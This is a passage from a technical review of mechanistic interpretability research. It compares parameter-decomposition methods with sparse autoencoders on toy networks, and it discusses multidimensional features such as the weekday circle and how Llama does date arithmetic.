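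At full strength, the first piece returns w₁ by itself, but with the other four also on, the output is 2.5 · w₁, and the five no longer add up to the network's weights. Random masks would expose the problem quickly, because they usually leave the unneeded pieces partly on. If only the first and third pieces stay on, for example, the output is 1.72 times as long as w₁ and points 16 degrees away from it. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe this failure in general terms. When a method has split a two-dimensional mechanism into many specialised pieces, turning some of the supposedly unneeded pieces back on makes the output too large and points it in the wrong direction.

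Adding a sixth component equal to −1.5 · I to the five full-strength pieces makes the total exactly the identity. On an input with the first feature on, the first piece alone still gives the right answer. This decomposition meets the sum requirement, but it fails the requirement that idle components can be removed in any combination. Removing the four idle pieces but keeping the sixth component turns w₁ into −0.5 · w₁, and removing only the sixth component turns it into 2.5 · w₁.

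Adding more pieces weakens each one further. With *n* vectors spread evenly around the circle, the full-strength pieces sum to *n*/2 times the identity, so each has to be scaled by 2/*n*. With 100 vectors, one piece alone would return only 2% of its input.

Perhaps some less symmetrical set of five pieces would do better, but a short count rules this out. If one may remove unneeded pieces in any combination, then each unneeded piece must contribute nothing by itself, so its V must be perpendicular to the feature that is on. As before, this can hold for at most one of the five features. Going through the five features one at a time and counting the pieces each needs, two pieces give a total of at least 8, three give at least 12, and five give at least 20. The importance penalty is therefore lowest with two. (The count assumes that the output must not change at all. A tolerance for small errors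 would loosen it slightly.)

The argument also relies on there being more features than dimensions. Suppose the middle layer had five dimensions and the five columns were linearly independent. We could then choose five pieces whose V vectors are each perpendicular to all the features but one. These pieces would add up to the identity, and each input would need only the pieces for its active features, so the identity would split into five sparse rank-one components. Whether a linear map forms a single component therefore depends on what passes through the layer. The claim holds when the features are in superposition or when most inputs use all the dimensions at once.

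### The basis inside the component

Many pairs of rank-one pieces add up to the two-dimensional identity. In one pair, one piece reads and writes along the horizontal axis and the other along the vertical axis. Rotating both axes together by any angle gives another pair, and the two directions don't have to be perpendicular. Since every pair sums to the same matrix, the network's weights don't determine which pair is correct. Looking for a concept behind either of SPD's two pieces would therefore mean interpreting an arbitrary choice.

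SPD's training penalty is somewhat lower for some pairs than for others. If V in one piece is perpendicular to one feature and V in the other is perpendicular to a different feature, the total count over the five features is 8, compared with 10 for pairs of axes at most other angles. But there are ten such pairs, one for each choice of two features out of five, and their penalties are equal. Even in these pairs, the directions would reflect the features that pass through the layer, while the layer itself acts the same way in every direction. Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about a larger always-on component in another toy network, where the individual pieces align with several features at once. They don't consider this a fault, because the pieces always act together and add up to the right matrix.

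### What a transcoder would find

A transcoder trained to imitate the identity layer can use the five-way split that fails as a decomposition of the weights. It can have one latent for each feature k, which reads and writes along wₖ, and let only the largest reading through. When the first feature is on, the readings are again 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Only the first latent is active, so the output is w₁, as it should be. The transcoder needs only one latent for an input that requires two rank-one pieces of the real layer.

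This works because a threshold removes the interference between latents, as Braun and colleagues explain when they compare transcoders with their method. The network's identity layer has no threshold, so the interference passes through it and disappears only at the ReLU after Wᵀ. The transcoder correctly identifies which features are present in the activations, but it adds a selection step that the identity layer doesn't perform.

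A transcoder can also keep improving as its dictionary grows. When two neighbouring features are on together, the middle layer holds a vector between their columns. With five latents, this vector can lie 36 degrees from the nearest latent's direction, and using a single latent then leaves an error 59% as long as the vector. With 50 latents spaced evenly around the circle, each input still uses one latent, but the largest angle is 3.6 degrees and the error is at most about 6%. The layer is the same in both cases, so the number of latents reflects how large a dictionary someone chose to train. This is a simple example of feature splitting.

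Parameter decomposition therefore blocks this kind of splitting in a linear layer whose features are in superposition. Both requirements are needed, because the −1.5 · I component satisfies the sum but fails the removal test. The experimental evidence from the identity map comes from only two toy networks of the same design, although Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) later found that a language model's decomposition also leaves extra capacity unused. To test whether the toy result carries over to realistic networks, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model at some layer and checking whether the decomposition returns it as a single high-rank component.

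### Circuits built to have rank five

An identity map is a special case because nearly all the features use it. Another mechanism could have several dimensions but be inactive most of the time. Chrisman and colleagues built a toy network to test this with their own method, Local Loss Landscape Decomposition (L3D).

L3D looks for directions in weight space but doesn't split up the weights themselves. For each input, it picks another input at random, measures the distance between the network's two outputs, and computes the gradient of that distance with respect to the weights. L3D trains a set of weight directions so that a few of them are enough to rebuild each gradient. To do the rebuilding, it measures the gradient along every direction, keeps the largest 10% of the readings across a batch, and adds up the corresponding directions. It resembles a sparse autoencoder that works on gradients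 instead of activations. The directions can have rank above one, but the analyst sets the rank beforehand. They don't have to add up to the network's weights, so the argument against splitting the identity five ways doesn't apply.

On the original toy model of superposition, L3D found five rank-one directions almost exactly parallel to the features. It left 19% of the gradients unexplained, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference when several features are on. To make different mechanisms share weights, they then trained a network with ten inputs and a five-dimensional middle layer to output weighted mixtures of its inputs. L3D found one direction per input, with an error of 6.4%, and the mixing weights computed from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92).

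For the higher-rank test, Chrisman and colleagues used 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group were always on or off together. Each group should then have one circuit of rank five. They gave the method eight directions and tried several ranks. In the rank-three version they show in full, six directions each matched one group and the other two went unused.

The grouping was therefore correct, but the test provides little evidence about rank. Rank-one directions rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as rank-five directions, which Chrisman and colleagues call interesting but don't explain. The data may be part of the reason. If the five inputs in an active group vary independently between 0 and 1, about 80% of their total squared size lies along the single direction in which all five rise together, because they are all positive. A rank-one direction could capture that part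 and miss only the differences among the five inputs. Inputs that could also be negative would have made a harder test.

Two other experiments allowed ranks above one. Chrisman and colleagues trained a network with four hidden layers to square each of five inputs, and split it into five directions of rank two. Each direction matched one input, but the error was 32%. They attribute much of this error to the 10% rule, which allows fewer than one of the five directions per input on average. They also decomposed an attention block in a small language model trained on children's stories, with 100 directions of rank up to 25 in each matrix. Many of these seemed to correspond to recognisable patterns, such as predicting "you" after "Thank", although the error was 40%. Nobody knew the true rank beforehand in either network, so these results can't show whether the method needed the extra ranks.

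Chrisman and colleagues are unsure whether a decomposition should include a circuit that is relevant to every output, which they call a sort of scaffolding for more specific circuits. L3D looks for directions that matter strongly for some inputs and hardly at all for others, and a circuit like the identity map doesn't fit that description. SPD has to include it somewhere, because its components must add up to the weights.

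## Days of the week on a circle: multidimensional features in language models

Trained language models also seem to use several dimensions for a single concept, though the evidence comes from their activations rather than their weights. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B for such concepts and found the weekday circle described earlier and a similar one for the months of the year. Braun and colleagues cite this work as a reason to want parameter components with more than one dimension.

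### What counts as one feature

Any two unrelated directions span a plane, so finding a concept in a plane doesn't show that it is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to every input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if rotating and shifting those numbers can split them into two groups, *a* and *b*, that are either statistically independent or form a mixture. Independence means that p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b), which is roughly true of latitude and longitude. In a mixture, *b* is exactly zero on some share of the inputs, and those inputs don't overlap with the rest. Dog breeds would be a mixture if each breed had its own direction. A feature that no rotation can split in either way is irreducible.

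Points spread evenly around a circle are irreducible. For any rotation of the axes, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates aren't independent. Also, no straight line contains more than two of the points. Taken literally, though, the definition would make seven exact points a mixture, because a line can pass through two of them and miss the other five.

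Real activations are never this exact, so Engels and colleagues use two graded measures. The first is the smallest amount of information that one coordinate gives about the other, over all rotations. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around a line. They also checked whether anything lies between the seven days on the circle. In a late layer of Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lands nearer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" nearer to Tuesday.

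To find candidates, the researchers grouped sparse autoencoder latents with similar directions. They rebuilt the model's activations from one group at a time and measured how irreducible the resulting cloud of points was. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The researchers could interpret few of the other high-ranking groups, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

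The circles usually appear in the second and third principal components, the directions along which the points vary most after the first. The circle's radius changes along the first component, which is a kind of intensity, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

### Whether the models use the circle

Engels and colleagues then asked the models 49 questions about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Mistral 7B got 31 weekday and 125 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the arithmetic, so the circles alone don't imply a mechanism that adds days.

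In the two models that can do the task, the researchers changed the activation on the word for the day. They moved its position on the circle to that of another day and replaced everything outside those two dimensions with the average over all prompts, so the circle held the only remaining information about the day at that word and layer. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the entire activation from a prompt with the other day. At layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the intended new answer scored 2.58 higher than the old one on average, or 2.01 higher with the plane found through the sparse autoencoder.

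Engels and colleagues also tried positions off the circle, from its centre out to twice its radius, and the answer depended on the angle. This is good evidence that the models read the day from a two-dimensional subspace. The researchers go further and call the circle the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, but the intervention only tests how the models read the input day, not how they add two days to it.

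### What a sparse autoencoder does with a circle

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a circle with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. (Two would be enough if its coefficients could be negative.) But many autoencoders are trained with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, and more latents make that sum smaller. For exact reconstruction of a circle of radius 1, the average sum is 1.27 with four evenly spaced latents, 1.05 with eight and 1.006 with 24. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on a circle and found that the latents tiled it more and more finely. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents.

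A feature manifold, in their title, is a feature whose values form a continuous shape such as this circle. They worry that an autoencoder might use its latents to tile common manifolds and never represent rarer features. In their model, the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+s), and the error on a manifold with *n* latents falls as n^−t. If t is larger than s, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary's size N. If t is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+t)/(1+s)). With s = 0.5 and t = 0.1, a dictionary 100 times larger finds about 29 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only three million features.

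It is unclear whether this happens in practice, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. When they let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoders stopped tiling. This is probably because a latent picks out a narrow arc by ignoring readings below a threshold, which works only if the points are about equally far from the centre. A vector of length 2 pointing 75 degrees away from a latent's direction gives about the same reading as a vector of length 0.5 pointing straight along it. The weekday shape in GPT-2 has a varying radius, so it may be one of the harmless cases.

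Autoencoders trained on a real model do break such shapes up. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five kinds of autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B and examined concepts including days, years, colours and temperatures. They found that many latents cover overlapping regions of a shape, and that rebuilding the shape takes far more latents than it has dimensions. They call this dilution. It falls between the ideal, in which a small fixed set of latents spans the whole shape and all of them are active at every point, and the other extreme, in which every latent covers its own patch. On the weekday circle, individual latents mostly respond to particular days.

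### Two replies that stay in activation space

One response is to regroup the latents afterwards. Engels and colleagues did this by comparing the latents' directions. This can miss latents that belong together, because latents for opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and two latents that span a plane can be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues instead look at which latents are active together or never together, after allowing for how often each is active on its own. In a small comparison with three latents for each of three concepts, this method separated the concepts clearly, while similarity of direction did not. It also found a shape nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

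Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the groups. Goodfire's plain-language account of the same work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, also calls for architectures designed for the task.

The other reply is a dictionary whose entries are subspaces from the start. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, call this a block-sparse featurizer. It rewrites an activation *a* as

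*a* ≈ z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + z₃D₃ + …,

where each D is now a block of several directions and each z is a list of coordinates within that block. In two of their three versions, the program keeps the few blocks whose coordinate lists are longest and sets the others to zero. Few blocks are active at once, but within an active block all coordinates can vary freely. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is the special case with one direction per block, as *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out. With larger blocks, a whole colour circle can switch on as one unit, in the words of *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026).

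The choice depends only on the length (norm) of the coordinate vector, so rotating the axes inside a block doesn't affect it. The individual directions within the two pieces of the identity map were arbitrary in the same way.

Fel and colleagues tested this on artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. Single blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each shape's variance, while single latents in a standard autoencoder recovered about 53%. That comparison favours blocks by design, since one latent can't reproduce a circle. Their results on real networks come from image models, where concepts typically took up two to four dimensions. The analyst still has to choose the block size. Larger blocks always reconstruct better, so Fel and colleagues choose the size by description length, much as Braun and colleagues do for ranks. Bushnaq and Sharkey, who developed the parameter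 methods, are among their co-authors. For language models, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) also uses low-dimensional subspaces as the basic unit.

Some researchers still defend single directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that some latents persist in every larger dictionary, which would make feature splitting less arbitrary than it looks.

So finding a unit with several dimensions doesn't require decomposing weights. Any advantage parameter components have here must be that they specify what the network does with the subspace.

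### Features as whatever sets off a mechanism

Braun and colleagues build their definition of a feature on that difference, tying each feature to the mechanism it activates. Under this definition, "cat or car" is a feature only if the network has a mechanism that serves cats and cars jointly. They criticize three older definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat or car" as good a feature as "cat". The second requires a property that people can interpret, which excludes concepts that people don't yet understand. The third requires a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, which explains one network by another and may leave out features with several dimensions.

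The mechanistic definition can differ from the statistical one in both directions. If latitude and longitude are independent in the data, Engels and colleagues count them as two features, but a mechanism that computes distances would need both. The weekday circle is irreducible under their definition, yet a network could have a rank-one mechanism that reads it along a single axis, for instance to tell weekends from the middle of the week. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. The mechanistic definition better fits the question of how a network computes, but applying it to a language model requires knowing the mechanisms first.

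Braun and colleagues also expect weights to explain feature geometry, including why related features have similar directions. Their example is a latent for Einstein that points in a similar direction to latents for physics, Germany and famous people. They contend that it points partly in the physics direction because the network applies its physics-related mechanisms to activations along that direction. On this account, Monday would lie next to Tuesday because later layers process the two days similarly.

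Another explanation is that the circle comes from statistics of the training text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. The main patterns in a table of such frequencies are sine and cosine waves, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. They proved that simple word-embedding models inherit this geometry from the statistics, and the predictions also matched large language models. The circle persisted even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months.

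Both explanations can be true, since the text shapes the weights during training. But Karkada and colleagues can predict the circle without knowing any mechanism that uses it. GPT-2 also has circles, even though it can't add days. This is weaker evidence that a circle can exist without a mechanism that uses it, and GPT-2 may well use its circles for something else. Braun and colleagues offer no experiment showing that mechanisms explain the circle.

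### The weights that "add two days" would need

Suppose a model answered "two days from Monday" by turning the weekday circle. Two days is two-sevenths of a full turn, or about 103 degrees. If v₁ and v₂ are the axes of the circle and u₁ and u₂ the axes on which the result goes, the weights would have to contain

u₁(c·v₁ − s·v₂)ᵀ + u₂(s·v₁ + c·v₂)ᵀ,

with c = cos 103° ≈ −0.22 and s = sin 103° ≈ 0.97. These are two rank-one pieces. As with the two pieces of the identity map, most inputs need both: here at least five of the seven days, which is enough overlap for the joining rule to merge them at the settings used earlier. "Add two days" would then be one component of rank two.

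The trouble comes with "add three days" and the rest. If one matrix held all seven rotations, each reading the same plane and writing to the same plane, they would add up to exactly zero. A network could store them separately only by giving each its own neurons or layers. It is more economical to have a single mechanism that takes the number of days as a second input. Turning by a variable angle requires products, as in

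cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y,

so this mechanism has to include a nonlinear step and can't be a single weight matrix.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) explains much of how Llama 3.1 8B does arithmetic on dates and times. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts 14 into February. It treats weekdays and hours the same way, so it doesn't find the answer by rotating the weekday circle. The circle is present on the word for the day, as in the models that Engels and colleagues studied. At the end of the prompt, the addition takes place in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues couldn't reliably find the circle at that position until layers 22 to 25.

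The researchers confirmed that the model computes an intermediate sum by copying the relevant subspace from a month question into a plain addition prompt. The model then produced the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never produced a month. For month questions the model had answered incorrectly, this method still recovered the correct sum in 63% of trials, so the model can add correctly and still fail to convert the sum to a month.

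The addition relies mainly on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero left it at 86%. Each neuron takes two readings of the activation, passes one through a smooth nonlinear function, multiplies the result by the other, and writes the product along one direction. In many of these neurons, one reading follows the day or month and the other follows the number to add. The neurons form groups that track the sum in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The calculation therefore uses circles for numbers, none of which has a period of seven.

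In this model, a component for "add two days" would have to include the attention weights that bring the day and the number to the end of the prompt, the weights into and out of the addition neurons, and the later weights that turn the sum into a day. The weights out of the neurons alone could have rank eleven, with one dimension for the cycle of 2 and two for each of the other five cycles. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model converts the sum into a day, so nobody knows which weights do this.

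These parts probably shouldn't form one component anyway. The same neurons add hours, months and plain numbers, while the conversion to weekdays is useful only for weekdays. If one in a hundred sums in the data involved weekdays, both parts would be used on about 1% of the inputs that use either, and the joining rule would keep them separate. Under Braun and colleagues' definition, the corresponding features would be something like "a sum is due here" and "the answer should be a weekday". "Two days later" would be a particular combination of inputs to shared components.

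No one has tested this account with parameter decomposition. Braun and colleagues left multidimensional features to future work. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such methods can identify multidimensional mechanisms in toy models. They don't claim this for their language model, where they mostly studied rank-one pieces without joining them. Their model would also be a poor choice for studying weekday arithmetic, because it is about half the size of GPT-2 small, which fails at the task.

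Decomposing a larger model would take a lot of compute, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest using only a chosen subset of the data. The choice of subset could determine the answer to this question, as in Filan's example of the car. If the subset contained only weekday questions, the model would always use the addition and the conversion together, so the joining rule would merge them into a single mechanism for adding days.

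## One hundred functions on fifty neurons, in one layer and spread over several

The same arithmetic neurons in Llama are used for hours, months and plain numbers, so a component for one kind of sum would have to share neurons with the others. To test whether parameter decomposition can separate functions that share neurons, Braun and colleagues built a toy network that has to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. They then divided the neurons between two layers, and Bushnaq and colleagues later used three, to see whether one component could span all the layers.

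### The task

The input is a list of 100 numbers. Each is zero 99% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. About 37% of lists contain nothing but zeros, another 37% have exactly one nonzero entry, and the rest have two or more. For each input the network should output

yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ),

which doubles positive numbers and leaves negative ones alone.

The network first places the inputs in a residual stream, a vector that runs through the whole network and to which each layer adds its output. The stream has 1,000 entries, and each input has its own random direction of length one in it. A layer of 50 ReLU neurons reads the stream and adds its result. The network then reads each output along the direction of the matching input:

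y = W_U W_E x + W_U W_out ReLU(W_in W_E x).

W_E writes the inputs into the stream, and its transpose, W_U, reads the outputs from it. Training changes only W_in and W_out, the two matrices that the decomposition methods split up.

The first term already returns x, and the neurons have to supply the ReLU. The returned x has small errors because random directions are never quite perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two of them typically overlap by about 0.03.

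The trained network treats all 100 inputs about equally and falls short on every one, rather than giving 50 of the functions one neuron each and ignoring the other 50. When input 42 is 1 and the rest are zero, output 42 is about 1.6 instead of 2. Braun and colleagues think the squared-error loss is responsible, because scaling up W_out would bring this output closer to 2 but would also magnify the errors in the other 99 outputs.

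Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation rather than using the existing term, computation in superposition. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) use that term for networks in which superposition helps perform the computation, rather than only compressing information to fit through a narrow layer. Their example is a one-layer network that computes the AND of every pair of its inputs. Such schemes depend on sparse inputs. Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended on sparsity less than computation in superposition should, but they couldn't establish this. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which studies a toy network for the AND task, also distinguishes the two ideas.

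### Which neurons serve which function

To see how the network divides its neurons among the functions, Braun and colleagues multiplied two numbers for each neuron *n* and function *i*:

contribution = (W_in W_E)ₙᵢ · (W_U W_out)ᵢₙ.

A neuron's contribution for input *i* is how strongly it reads that input multiplied by how strongly it writes to output *i*. For example, a neuron that reads an input at 0.5 and writes to the matching output at 0.4 contributes 0.2. When a single positive input is on, the neurons that read it negatively stay inactive, and the contributions of the others add up to the slope of the layer's response. For input 42, this sum must be about 0.6, because the total slope is about 1.6 and the stream itself supplies 1.

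APD began with 130 components because some "die" in training, after which no input activates them. For each of the 100 functions, it found a component that used the same neurons as the original network, though their contributions were somewhat too small. Braun and colleagues attribute much of this to setting *k* at 1.28 components per input when on average only one input is on, which split some functions among several components. They didn't want a perfect match anyway, because the original contributions include interference from other functions.

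Even if a component has the right neurons, the network may still need it when its input is off. To test this, Braun and colleagues removed half of the components at a time. In one set of runs they kept the components for the inputs that were on, and in the other they always removed them. With only input 42 on, removing half of the unrelated components barely changed the output over 10,000 trials. On data like the training data, the error stayed fairly low when the relevant components were kept and rose sharply when they were removed.

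In both sets of runs, though, the errors fell into two clusters. Some components computed one function and part of another. When such a component was treated as unrelated and removed, the error rose whenever its second input was on. Leaving it in place reduced the error in the runs that were supposed to fail. The test also chose components at random, so it measured the effect of typical removals, not the worst ones.

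### One output matrix or a hundred pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same network with SPD. For W_in, they found 100 rank-one pieces, each serving one function, in agreement with the earlier result. The results differed for W_out, the matrix that carries the neurons' outputs back to the stream. APD had split it into 100 components that roughly matched the inputs, while SPD split it into 50 pieces. A single active input seemed to require all 50, so Bushnaq and colleagues count them as one component of rank 50, which is the whole matrix.

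They say they had thought beforehand that either answer was possible. They now consider APD's answer wrong and attribute it to a badly chosen *k*. Braun and colleagues chose *k* by counting the active inputs, which makes sense if each function has its own component and nothing is shared. APD's simplicity term may also have played a part. It penalizes a rank-50 component for all 50 ranks on every input that uses it, which can push training to split the component.

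The argument about the identity map supports SPD here. When one positive input is on, the 50 neurons' activations form a pattern, and each of the 100 functions has its own. A piece UVᵀ of W_out is idle for a function only if V is perpendicular to that function's pattern. In 50 dimensions, V can be perpendicular to at most 49 linearly independent patterns. Unless the patterns have special structure, the network therefore needs each piece for at least 51 of the 100 functions, and adding pieces beyond 50 only increases the number in use.

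W_out can also be divided into 100 pieces by output, so that each piece writes to only one output. The final matrix in the toy model of superposition splits this way because the ReLU after it removes the other pieces' false readings. Nothing after W_out does this. When input 42 is on, the layer also writes small amounts to the other 99 outputs, and a decomposition that drops the pieces for those outputs loses these amounts. Whether W_out is one part or a hundred therefore depends on whether the small amounts are noise or something the network uses.

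The number of pieces SPD finds depends on the weight of its importance penalty. If the penalty is too weak, a single input activates many pieces of W_in. At the weight Bushnaq and colleagues chose, W_in has 100 pieces and W_out has 50. If the penalty is too strong, W_out breaks into roughly one piece per input, and many of these pieces also have small importances for other inputs. This decomposition is close to the one they reject in APD's case.

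One reason they prefer the middle setting is that, under the strong penalty, the importances of needed pieces fall far below 1 and the masked network reproduces the original badly. An analyst could notice both signs without already knowing the network's parts. The later correction to SPD's masks also removed most of this splitting, which suggests it was an artefact.

Two details complicate the comparison between the methods. The single-layer SPD run started with 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it could not have found more than 100 pieces in W_in. Later runs on deeper versions started with 400 and 500 and still ended with one piece per input, so the limit probably didn't create the result. Bushnaq and colleagues also cite a closer match in neuron contributions, but they calculated these differently for each method. The APD calculation multiplies two factors from the same component, while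 the SPD calculation multiplies one piece of W_in by the whole of W_out. If the reading and writing halves of an APD component are both 10% too small, the contribution is 19% too small, but if an SPD piece of W_in is 10% too small, the contribution is only 10% too small.

The claim that every input uses the whole output matrix also has minor exceptions. The published importance maps show single inputs at 0.75. An input of all zeros needs none of the matrix, and a single negative input probably needs little of it, because the layer should then add nothing. This doesn't affect the grouping, since the pieces would all be inactive at the same time.

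### What the neurons are really doing

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, worked out where the network gets its advantage over the one-neuron-per-function strategy. It comes from the small overlaps between the random directions in the stream. Because of these overlaps, the first term of the network returns x plus a little of every other input in each output. To hit its targets, the layer has to produce

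ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_U W_E.

The mixing matrix M cancels the stray amounts. Nobody had intended it to be part of the task.

Bhagat and colleagues then trained a simpler network that had no stream and let them set M directly. When M was the size the stream produces, the network behaved like the original. As they made M smaller, the advantage shrank, and at zero it vanished. They also trained a network with M and then switched it to targets without M, and its error immediately rose to at least that of the simple strategy. So the correction makes the better score possible.

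Suppose M is zero and only one input is on, with a positive value. The layer's 100 outputs are then that value times a fixed list of 100 numbers. Placed side by side, the lists for all 100 inputs form a 100-by-100 matrix, whose rank can't exceed 50 because every output is computed from the same 50 neurons. The ideal matrix is the identity, whose 100 singular values are all 1. A rank-50 matrix can match at most 50 of them, so its squared error is at least half that of a layer that outputs only zeros. Computing 50 functions perfectly and ignoring the rest already reaches this limit. Sharing neurons can spread the error more evenly over the functions but can't reduce the total.

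With M included, the ideal matrix for positive inputs is I + M. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, its singular values range from about 0.3 to 1.5. The layer can match the 50 largest and ignore the 50 smallest, which account for only about a quarter of the sum of squares. In the units Bhagat and colleagues use, the simple strategy has an error of 0.083 per active input, and the trained network reaches about 0.06.

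This agrees with their finding that the neurons' directions lie mostly in the space of M's 50 largest eigenvalues. It isn't a full account of the network, and they don't claim it is. Weights they built by hand from M alone beat the simple strategy but not the trained network.

The result favours SPD's interpretation of the output matrix. The small amounts that the layer writes to the other 99 outputs are partly corrections for M, so they are part of the network's computation and a decomposition shouldn't discard them as noise.

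This also makes the network a weaker test of the methods, which were supposed to recover functions computed in superposition. It probably doesn't compute any functions that way. Both decomposition papers present the network as a case with known mechanisms, but they give different answers for one of its two matrices, and nobody has fully reverse-engineered it.

Even the agreement on W_in is easier to achieve than it sounds. W_in reads 100 inputs, each nearly always zero, along 100 linearly independent directions. Any such matrix, even one with random weights, can be split into one piece per input, because a piece is multiplied by zero when its input is off. Finding the 100 directions in a 1,000-dimensional stream without being given them is an achievement for SPD, but the split reveals little about how the neurons compute.

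### A version that does compute in superposition

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, changed the task to favor sharing neurons. (Heimersheim also worked on APD and on the study of the mixing matrix.) They removed the residual stream, which sets M to zero, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error instead of its square. A hundred errors of 0.1 add up to the same squared loss as one error of 1, but only a hundredth of its fourth-power loss. Training should therefore favor small errors on every function over large errors on a few.

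With squared error, their network computed only half of the functions. With fourth-power error, it computed all 100 about equally well, and its fourth-power loss was about 28 times lower than that of the one-neuron-per-function strategy. Every exponent above 2 they tried, including 2.5, had the same effect.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of how the network works. Each input has a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons that it switches on. Its weights to those neurons are about 0.34, and its weights to the others are about −0.02, which is low enough for the ReLU to set them to zero. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, so it undoes the encoding about as well as a linear map can. When they put the activation values from one input's codeword on the neurons of another's, the largest output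 was always the one for the second codeword. Given the list of codewords, three numbers are enough to build a network whose loss is 1.13 times that of the trained one.

They plan to test APD and SPD on this network but haven't yet published results. The output matrix should decompose differently this time, because an inactive neuron contributes nothing to the output. W_out can be split into 50 rank-one pieces, one per neuron, and a single positive input needs only five to seven of them. The 51-function count excluded this special structure. Of the 21 or so codewords that contain at least one of two neurons, about one contains both. This overlap of roughly 5% is far below the 44% at which the joining rule merged pieces in the earlier examples. The right answer here would be 50 separate components, not a single component of rank 50.

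That makes it a better test of the output matrix, because in the original network a method that failed to split W_out would have given the same answer as one that correctly found it indivisible.

### Two layers, then three

For the multi-layer version, Braun and colleagues kept the 100 inputs and the 1,000-entry stream but put 25 neurons in each of two layers. The trained network used neurons from both layers for its functions. Its responses looked much like those of the one-layer network.

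APD, starting with 200 components, again found components that matched individual functions, and their weights extended over both layers. Removing half of the components gave results similar to those in the one-layer network. However, more components served two functions than in that network, and some functions were still split across several components. As before, a lower *k* reduced this splitting but led more components to serve two functions.

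Limiting each component to rank one in every matrix almost eliminated both. A rank-one piece of W_in writes to the same pattern of neurons whatever it reads, so it can't serve two functions that use different neurons. With this limit, even the generous *k* of 1.28 caused little trouble.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed this network with SPD and added one with 17 neurons in each of three layers and 102 inputs. They report that APD struggled with anything deeper than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings. The results for SPD were:

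| Neurons | Inputs | Pieces in each input matrix | Output matrices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in one layer | 100 | 100 | rank 50 |
| 25 in each of two layers | 100 | 100 | rank 50 |
| 17 in each of three layers | 102 | 102 | rank 51 |

Each function's component has one rank-one piece in every layer's input matrix, so it has three pieces in the three-layer network. The output matrices of all the layers form one large component.

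SPD was less reliable here than on one layer. Its results varied with the random starting point, and Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't yet investigated this variation. In the two-layer network, the pieces' neuron contributions were consistently slightly larger than the original ones. The researchers don't know why, but they suspect the settings because the discrepancy didn't appear with one layer or three.

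As in their other toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues grouped SPD's rank-one pieces into these components by eye, already knowing the correct grouping. An automatic rule would probably have grouped the pieces for the functions the same way. In the importance maps, the pieces for input 42 are used when input 42 is on and not when another input is on. They are therefore used on nearly all the same inputs, and joining them shortens the description.

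The large output component is a weaker case. Its pieces join because the network needs all of them whenever it computes anything. The two output matrices could equally be separate mechanisms that are always used together, since the joining rule would merge those too.

How much the layers work together is also debatable. Both read the same input from the stream and add their shares of the same output to it, so they could work almost like one layer of 50 neurons cut in half. The neuron-contribution measure is calculated as if they were one layer, by stacking their matrices and leaving out anything the second layer receives from the first. The experiments therefore show that pieces in different layers can belong to one function, which is a weaker result than recovering a calculation whose later steps depend on earlier ones.

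### Why spreading out costs extra

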